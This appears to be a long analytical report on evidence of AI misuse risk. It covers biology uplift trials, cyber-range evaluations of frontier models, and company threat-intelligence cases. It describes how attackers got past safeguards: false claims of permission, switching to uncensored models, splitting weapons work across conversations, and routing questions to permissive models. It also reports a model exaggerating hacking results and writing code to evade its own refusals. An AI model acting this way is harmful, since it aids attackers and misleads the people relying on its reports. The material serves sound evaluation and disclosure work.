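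In November 2026, Reflection published a trial of Beam with only twenty participants, none of whom had a science background. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56.

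The trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices, because nobody worked with only the internet for comparison. Judging by the zeros, most complete beginners would probably get nowhere in five hours with either model. But any danger from mass access would come from the few who do well, and the trial was too small to show how common they are. One success in ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

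### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Biology questions and coding | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
| Future of Life Institute on Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Basic internet | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.53 times the marks |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | 18 biologists | Internet only | Virus protocol | 0.64 of the marks against 0.37; none complete |
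| Gupta and colleagues | 527 red teams | Search engine | Attack plans in four domains | Material uplift only for radiological plans |
| Reflection | 20 novices | Another open-weight model | Virus protocol | Median of zero in both groups |

The gains are largest when the problem is already defined. A VCT question describes what went wrong and lists the possible explanations, so the test-taker only has to recognise the true ones. A person writing a protocol has to work out what to ask, notice which answers are bad and make the steps fit together. In Reflection's tests, Beam scored more than twice as high as experts on virology questions and ranked first of 13 models on questions about human pathogens. Yet nine out of ten novices using it scored zero on the plan.

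Expertise matters for the same reason. Anthropic's later trials used biologists with PhDs, while Reflection's used people without science backgrounds. According to Anthropic's September card, users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, while others carry them forward. The card's reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses.

Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic says in its Mythos Preview card that it uses the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. Reflection asks whether Beam adds to what people can already download. Each standard suits the company that uses it, since Anthropic sells access to guarded models and Reflection gives its models away. But Anthropic has a good reason for its choice, because if every developer compared its model only with the previous one, the danger could grow a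 great deal without anyone finding a significant increase.

### From a score to a weapon

A score is evidence of danger only if it predicts what people can do with the model. Some of the tests predict this poorly. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on one long virology task, and Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking guide rewards. The company also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades synthesis companies' screening. It found that the automatic marking could pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject some that might.

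Even a valid score on a written test measures only part of the work. In an invented example, 5% of novices can write a workable protocol and 5% of those can carry it out, so 0.25% succeed. A model then raises the share who can write one to 17%. If the additional people are as good in the laboratory as the others, the success rate rises in proportion, to 0.85%. If none of them can carry out a protocol, it stays at 0.25%. Written tests can't distinguish these cases. A study that gave the same people both the written questions and the laboratory work could, but nobody appears to have published one.

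The laboratory trial with 153 novices gives some reason for doubt, because its participants used models of about the same generation as those in the study by Zhang and colleagues and gained no significant advantage on the core tasks. The test scores are still relevant, because a model that couldn't answer virology questions could hardly help anyone make a virus. Rising scores therefore remove one reason to think the danger impossible. They matter more for people who already have laboratory skills.

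Anthropic has sometimes claimed more than its published trials support. It wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". In its trials, biologists wrote better protocols with a model than with the internet alone, but none of those protocols was complete. Open-weight models also score about as high on the VCT.

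### Who finds company trials convincing

Only a developer can easily supply a version of its best closed model without safeguards, so some of this research has to happen inside companies or with their help, though outside graders scored several of the plans. The results don't fit a single motive very well. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, which commits it to expensive filters, but not the higher threshold for novel weapons. A company could have claimed both if it wanted only to advertise danger, or denied both if it wanted only to avoid costs, so the mixed result will reassure readers who already trust Anthropic's researchers.

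Sceptics reply that the company chose the tasks, the markers and the thresholds, and that its conclusions rest on very few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that fewer than ten people may have taken part in the expert evaluations, and that only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. Given this disagreement, a different three experts could have produced a different conclusion, and a panel this small may miss a danger as easily as exaggerate it.

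Unpublished marking guides are harder to judge. But a list of the errors that ruin a virus protocol could also help someone get the protocol right. For this reason, Reflection's contractors left several key steps out of their marking guide, so even a high-scoring plan might not work. Amazon was more open than most. It published its decision rule, group sizes and excerpts from its instructions to markers, but not the attack plans.

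## Cyber evaluations and the argument over Claude Mythos

Computer security is easier to test than biology because researchers can build something close to the real target. A model that takes over a copy of a company's network has done much of what a criminal would have to do, and a computer can check whether it succeeded. Written biology tests have no such check. Scores on cyber tests rose quickly in 2026. When Anthropic kept its best hacking model from the public that April, critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger.

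### From beginner tasks to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models. Its simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level challenges. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

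That percentage probably depends on a small number of problems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 70-task version of the test set, used for comparisons over time. It has only eight expert-level tasks, which typically require at least ten years' experience.

AISI also estimates a time horizon, the length of task (in expert human time) that a model completes 80% of the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

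$$2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test was too easy to show how far its horizon extended.

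Real attacks chain many steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The second range, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment.

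| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Automated only |
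| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated only |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The results on The Last Ones therefore can't show on their own that the later version of Mythos Preview was better than the early one, although the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the early one had failed to do.

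The limits of the first two ranges matter more than the number of attempts. The models started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could on its own attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

### A harder range falls in November

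AISI then built a range to answer that question. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for a lot longer. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours and about $50.

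*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out the many caveats AISI published. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first getting through the outer ones.

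The setup error makes Zero Energy a weaker test of a hardened network than its designers wanted, but it doesn't explain the gap between models, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, found a similar jump with different problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

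AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary user gets. But this is the right condition for testing the weapons rationale, because it approximates what someone would have after a completely successful jailbreak.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest grade in its framework, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI also paused internal work involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The pause slowed the company's own staff, which makes it better evidence of real concern than the rating alone.

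### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. Anthropic called the model's arrival "a watershed moment for security" and said in the announcement that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

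A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is what an attacker builds to take advantage of it. Building an exploit is often much harder than noticing the flaw. Anthropic's researchers said exploits worried them most. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at building exploits one of the primary reasons for its restricted release.

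The Financial Times, citing several people with knowledge of the matter, reported a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Both explanations may be true, and a company short of computing power would welcome a safety reason to limit access. The shortage would explain why Anthropic had few customers for the model, but not why it chose partners who maintain widely used software or offered them up to $100 million in credits.

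### The sceptics' case

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport made the case against the alarm for general readers. He noted that researchers had used GPT-4 to exploit known vulnerabilities in 2024, and that Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one well-known cyber benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid but ordinary progress. He is right that the skill wasn't new. His reading of the scores is more doubtful, because Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

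Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also dismissed the alarm, but his opinion carries less weight here than a test run by AISLE, a company that sells AI-based bug hunting.

AISLE gave a range of models the pieces of code containing the most publicised flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models caught a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a small open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). Results were mixed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One open-weight model worked out the whole problem, while another marked the code as sound.

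This test was narrower than many readers thought. AISLE had chosen the right piece of code out of a huge program and sometimes added a hint about what to look for, while Mythos Preview had to search on its own. AISLE acknowledged the difference and argued that a good automated system could narrow the search. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The models also raised many false alarms. When AISLE showed them the FreeBSD code after the flaw had been fixed, only one reliably recognised it as safe, and three made up a reason to call it vulnerable in every run. A model that calls everything vulnerable will catch every real flaw. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 pieces of code have a serious flaw. A model that flags all 100, along with half of the sound pieces, produces 5,050 alarms, of which about 2% are real. A second model that misses 20 of the flaws but wrongly flags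 only 1% of the sound pieces produces 179 alarms, of which about 45% are real. The second model is far more useful to anyone with limited time, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

Other companies' attempts show how much the set-up matters. Vidoc Security ran Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding tool, and the model found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. When Semgrep asked both models to search the relevant files without hints, neither found it. All three companies sell security products or services, so each had some interest in the outcome of the comparison.

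### How many findings were real

Critics also complained that people had checked very few of the thousands of vulnerabilities. Around the launch, outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. By 22 May, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate flaws from 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%.

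Anthropic sends its most serious findings for review first, so the 1,900 reviewed candidates are not a random sample, and the rest may well include more mistakes. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points and would suggest that about 20,900 of the candidates are real.

Reviewers agreed less often with the model's severity ratings in the larger sample. TechRadar reports that they had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62.4%. The claim that the model found thousands of real flaws holds up well, but it overstated how serious many of them were.

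Sceptics most often cite the result from curl, a data-transfer program that many other products use. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools, several of which had already searched the code. AISLE's founder has since said that his company's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the maintainers had dealt with Mythos Preview's findings. His claim weakens the argument that the earlier tools had left Mythos Preview nothing to find.

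### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, resolves much of this argument by assessing the two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

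The gap is clearest on two newer and harder benchmarks. On ExploitBench, models try to exploit real, already patched flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine with 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model did so in the same set-up. On ExploitGym, it succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's creators think only 60–70% of those flaws can be exploited, so Mythos Preview managed roughly a quarter of the possible ones. The main ExploitGym runs had security defences switched off, which makes ExploitGym the easier test in that respect. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on both benchmarks itself, but ExploitBench's academic creators checked the results.

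Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos Preview had improved the discovery of flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase coincided with the model's launch, but also with a surge in spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery came mostly from fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws mattered.

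AISLE's test did little to weaken Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model, because AISLE only asked the models it tested to describe how an exploit might work. The test did more to weaken the publicity, which emphasized thousands of newly found flaws. Anthropic was partly responsible for the confusion, because its critics were responding to a claim it had made prominently.

Sceptics also argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, that it matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, and that no disaster followed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* made the comparison widely known. The comparison was accurate for the early version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested first, but Anthropic gave its partners a stronger, later version. GPT-5.5 also did much worse on ExploitBench, so its uneventful release is weak evidence about what would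 have happened if Mythos Preview had been released to the public.

Any restriction could only delay wider access to these capabilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether they would keep up after such a large jump in capability. Cheng and colleagues themselves expected models of that level to be widely available within six to 12 months of May.

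### Vulnerabilities, fixes and attacks

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. By the autumn of 2026, he said, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

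A vulnerability is not in itself a harm, and defenders looking for flaws to fix found many of these. The number of flaws also doesn't measure how much damage attackers do, because they can use one flaw against thousands of victims and another against a single company.

Fixes for the flaws Anthropic reported have come more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a model can write reports much faster than they can handle them.

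By 22 May, less than three weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters, open-source maintainers had merged only 97 fixes. This weakens the case that the restricted release gave defenders a useful head start. The head start was probably worth more to companies in Project Glasswing, which could repair their own products faster.

NCSC officials warned throughout the autumn of a wave of attacks that had not yet come. Martin noted in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported on 3 November, the day Horne launched the agency's annual report, that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

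Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw. Users of the most popular tool included state-sponsored groups.

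The two November statements can both be true. If existing criminals switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks rise even when the total doesn't, and the added harm may be small. The NCSC did think the tools made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is real uplift. But these attackers didn't need a model that could build difficult new exploits, which is the capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

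### Stronger evidence than in biology

The evidence of what models can do is much stronger for cyber than for biology. AISI watched models complete whole attacks, whereas most biology tests measure answers or plans. The one large laboratory trial in biology found no significant benefit on its main measure. AISI also doesn't sell models. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days before the public release, far faster than anyone could run a laboratory trial.

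The biology trials are better in one respect, because they compared people who had a model with people who didn't. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy. That comparison matters less when the model works alone. A beginner with only a search engine has very little chance of finishing a job that takes an expert 20 hours, but with an unguarded model may only have to start it. The beginner would still need a target, a way into the network and a way to avoid getting caught.

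Most cyberattacks also do far less harm than a successful biological attack would. Taking over a research network can ruin a company. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people, and the Cooling Tower result is the closest AISI has come to testing for that. So the cyber results justify strong filters against hacking help mainly because attacks are likely and frequent. The case for filters on biology depends on a much less likely event with a far higher death toll, and the cyber results are not evidence that such an event is more probable.

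## What threat-intelligence reports show about state hackers, weapons research and bypassed safeguards

The main public evidence on whether dangerous people would use chatbots comes from companies' threat-intelligence reports. The evidence is now strong that state hackers and criminals use chatbots for cyberattacks, but much less clear for biological weapons. In many of the reported cases, nobody needed a sophisticated jailbreak.

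### How a company catches a hacker

A chatbot company can see what a suspect typed, which the victim's security staff usually can't. Automated filters flag suspicious conversations, and investigators then look for other accounts that use the same servers or behave the same way. Some cases start with an outside tip. The company usually bans the accounts, adds what it learned to its filters, and passes information to governments or other developers.

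Attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts, is less certain. Investigators compare a suspect's language, targets and servers with those of known groups. The conversations can also contain identifying details. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), investigators identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

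But the company sees only its own service. It can watch someone write malware without learning whether they used it, and it doesn't know about people who avoided suspicion or chose another model. Its reports therefore cover only the cases it caught and chose to publish.

Outsiders can check part of such a report. Companies often publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and domain names, which other defenders can look for in their own records. But outsiders can't read the conversations, so they have to trust the company's account of what the user asked for and how much the model helped.

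### From translation to break-ins

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported on five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate documents, fix code and draft deceptive emails. OpenAI closed their accounts and said its models offered only limited, incremental help beyond existing tools. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. Companies that wanted only to advertise danger would probably not have published such modest findings, though both also had an interest in reassuring customers.

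Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a far more ambitious campaign. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and blamed a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

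Anthropic estimates that Claude Code, its programming agent, did 80 to 90% of the group's hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

That percentage describes how the work was divided and doesn't measure uplift. A state agency can hire hackers, and this group relied mostly on open-source security tools that people could have run themselves. Claude mainly saved skilled labour, which probably let the group attack more targets at once. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

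Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and didn't explain what evidence linked the campaign to the Chinese state, so outsiders had little to check. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, describes the campaign much as Anthropic did but is slightly more cautious about the culprit, calling it a "likely" China-linked group.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of how attackers use a chatbot than individual cases can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. So most of these people wanted help preparing an attack, and few used the model to carry one out.

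Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have to have become

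$$\frac{0.561/0.439}{0.335/0.665} \approx 2.5$$

times as likely to catch and document a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one. That would be a large improvement in six months. But Anthropic did expand its detection after the Chinese campaign, which fell in the second half of the study, and the researchers included only accounts they could describe in detail. The increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

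The score also adds its three parts, whereas a traditional risk formula would multiply them, so an account can score fairly high with no known victim. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but it means 56% is not the share of accounts that did serious damage.

### The attacks of 2026

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical. Anthropic linked one Russian-speaking operator to a known state espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took a particular interest in military drones. When security software recognised the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it.

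The Chinese-speaking group with the two students targeted about fifty organisations and ran automated research that found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14.

Anthropic claims that such campaigns would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. Nobody ran the comparison that would measure this, and "uplift" in the report is the investigators' judgement about speed, scale and depth. Still, one person breaking into 14 organisations is much harder to dismiss than a high benchmark score. Anthropic also says that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, but worked faster and against more victims.

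Other companies describe the same trend. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for September, which covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". In November Google wrote that attackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompts to systems of AI agents that work on their own. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in October, describes North Korean groups expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. All three companies sell both AI and security services, so they may share a bias towards alarming findings, although they have access to different evidence.

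There is no longer serious doubt that malicious people would use the models for cyberattacks. The reports also support the claim that the models give attackers real help, at least in working faster and with less labour. But most of these cases involved espionage, theft and extortion, and none caused mass casualties.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Strong filters may partly explain this, but Mythos was never open to the public, and Fable was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Careful attackers may also have gone undetected.

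### Logs from the attackers' own computers

Programming agents such as Claude Code keep logs on the user's computer, and some attackers left theirs exposed. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, analysed a large collection of these logs from several companies' products in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026). Because Talos didn't depend on the developers to supply the conversations, its findings are the best check on the developers' accounts.

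Talos found that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Most attackers told the model that they had permission, and it complied. One model objected to helping someone who ran attacks that flooded websites with traffic, but by then the person had already built the tools. Another attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which complied.

Talos's sample is also selective, because Talos could study only people who carelessly left their logs exposed and whose use of AI looked interesting. Some were looking for software flaws to report for a reward, which can be legitimate. The findings can't show what share of malicious requests the models refused, but they do make it hard to argue that an attacker needed much ingenuity to get help in 2026.

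Talos and Anthropic differ on how much an attacker's skill matters. Talos found that beginners could produce malicious programs that worked but had limited functions and were hard to improve, while skilled attackers built far more sophisticated ones. Anthropic wrote in September that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score.

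The risk score reflects what users asked for and how much the model contributed, whereas Talos looked at the quality of what users built. A beginner can ask for something very dangerous and end up with something that barely works, so the Talos evidence is more relevant to the narrower question of whether models turn novices into capable attackers. It suggests that they do so only partly.

### Rockets and drones

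Of the groups in the September report, one in northern Yemen came closest to a weapon capable of mass killing. It used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's filters blocked many of its requests but not all. The group hid the purpose of the software and spread the work across many conversations. It then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

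Anthropic describes five other cases from China and Russia. One involved software for a swarm of attack drones. Another involved a system for planning attacks on air defences, and the user changed its default targets to sites in Taiwan. These are conventional weapons, which the original rationale mostly left out. The people involved already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of programmers they would otherwise have needed. The cases are good evidence that people building weapons will use a commercial chatbot if they can, but weaker evidence that they depend on one, because the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

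### The five biological cases

The same report describes five cases of possible biological weapons work on Anthropic's platform, all involving working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic believes this is the first time any private company has published evidence of such work on its own platform.

| Research | What Anthropic's safeguards did | Reasons for concern |
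|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the request for help with a grant application | The applicants planned the work at a military research institute |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the researcher to two weak models | The virus could cause a pandemic if it spread between people |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour | The plan involved live viruses at a state-associated laboratory |
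| An atlas of animal venoms and a tool for optimising them | Largely allowed the work | Some of the molecules cause paralysis, and a state programme supported the project |
| Redesigning toxins | Largely allowed the work | The researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports |

The chikungunya case is the most detailed. Anthropic's filter blocked the request in May 2026, and investigators traced it to an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. The service's developer had complained about refusals and arranged for sensitive questions to go to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit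 papers and other material from the chikungunya research.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thought the models gave limited, mostly clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing. It also considered the case a success for its filters, because they had kept the researcher from using stronger models.

Anthropic could not establish what any of these people intended. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people make either vaccines or weapons. Anthropic says that it is not claiming they meant harm and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

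Two former US officials who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication were alarmed by it. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to build dangerous pathogens. Weber's description goes well beyond Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research.

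Other specialists found the cases inconclusive. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said nobody could determine from them whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health, and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding, and whether the country had an active weapons programme. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the cases could have involved legitimate scientists getting round a regional block to use the tools their American and European colleagues have.

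Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better than Weber's. Anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon, so hiding it is very weak evidence of intent. The request for vague descriptions of toxins is more suspicious, but a scientist might also make it to protect unpublished or politically sensitive work. Anthropic may have seen details that would justify more concern. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries partly because identifying innocent scientists could put them at risk.

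The people in these cases also aren't the kind the weapons rationale is mainly about. They were trained scientists with institutions behind them, and at least some had laboratories. None was a novice, a terrorist or an angry loner. The cases show that scientists doing potentially dangerous research want these models enough to evade controls. That only weakly supports the premise that people planning mass murder with a biological weapon would turn to a chatbot, because nobody has established that any of the five was planning such an attack.

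### The complaint that nobody can check

In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who dismissed the September report as more "stuff that cannot be verified" from Anthropic, repeated by uncritical journalists. The complaint is mostly right about the biological cases, because outsiders can't test Anthropic's account or judge the scientists' intentions for themselves without the names, conversations or research plans. Weber and Monarez's review of the report doesn't substitute for examining the conversations behind it.

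It is much less fair to the cyber cases. Anthropic published addresses, domains and malware names for several of them, which it did not do in November 2025. Two months before the report, Microsoft independently described how the Russian-speaking operator stole information from hotel guests. One of the propaganda cases began with a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the group's research independently confirmed who was involved. None of this confirms how much Claude helped, but it makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the operations.

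Anthropic also disclosed several embarrassing facts, including that its model wrote code for avoiding its own refusals and that a banned operator returned within days. These admissions make the account more believable, because a company trying only to look responsible would have had little reason to reveal them. Selection is still a problem, since Anthropic decided which cases to publish and which details to include.

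A developer could answer much of the objection by letting independent biologists and intelligence specialists read a random sample of flagged conversations under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own conclusions. The sample would need to be random because reviewers who see only the worst cases can't judge how common they are. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but noted that its efforts were voluntary. No US policy required the company to look for them.

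### How much the jailbreaks mattered

No company has published the share of malicious users who got past refusals, so nobody can say precisely how often these users succeeded because of a jailbreak. The cases do show several patterns.

Many attackers lied about their purpose. The Chinese group in 2025 claimed to be doing defensive security testing, and most of the attackers in the Talos logs said they had permission. Such a lie counts as a jailbreak if the model would otherwise have refused. A filter that detects odd wording or code words won't help much, because the request may be identical to an honest security tester's.

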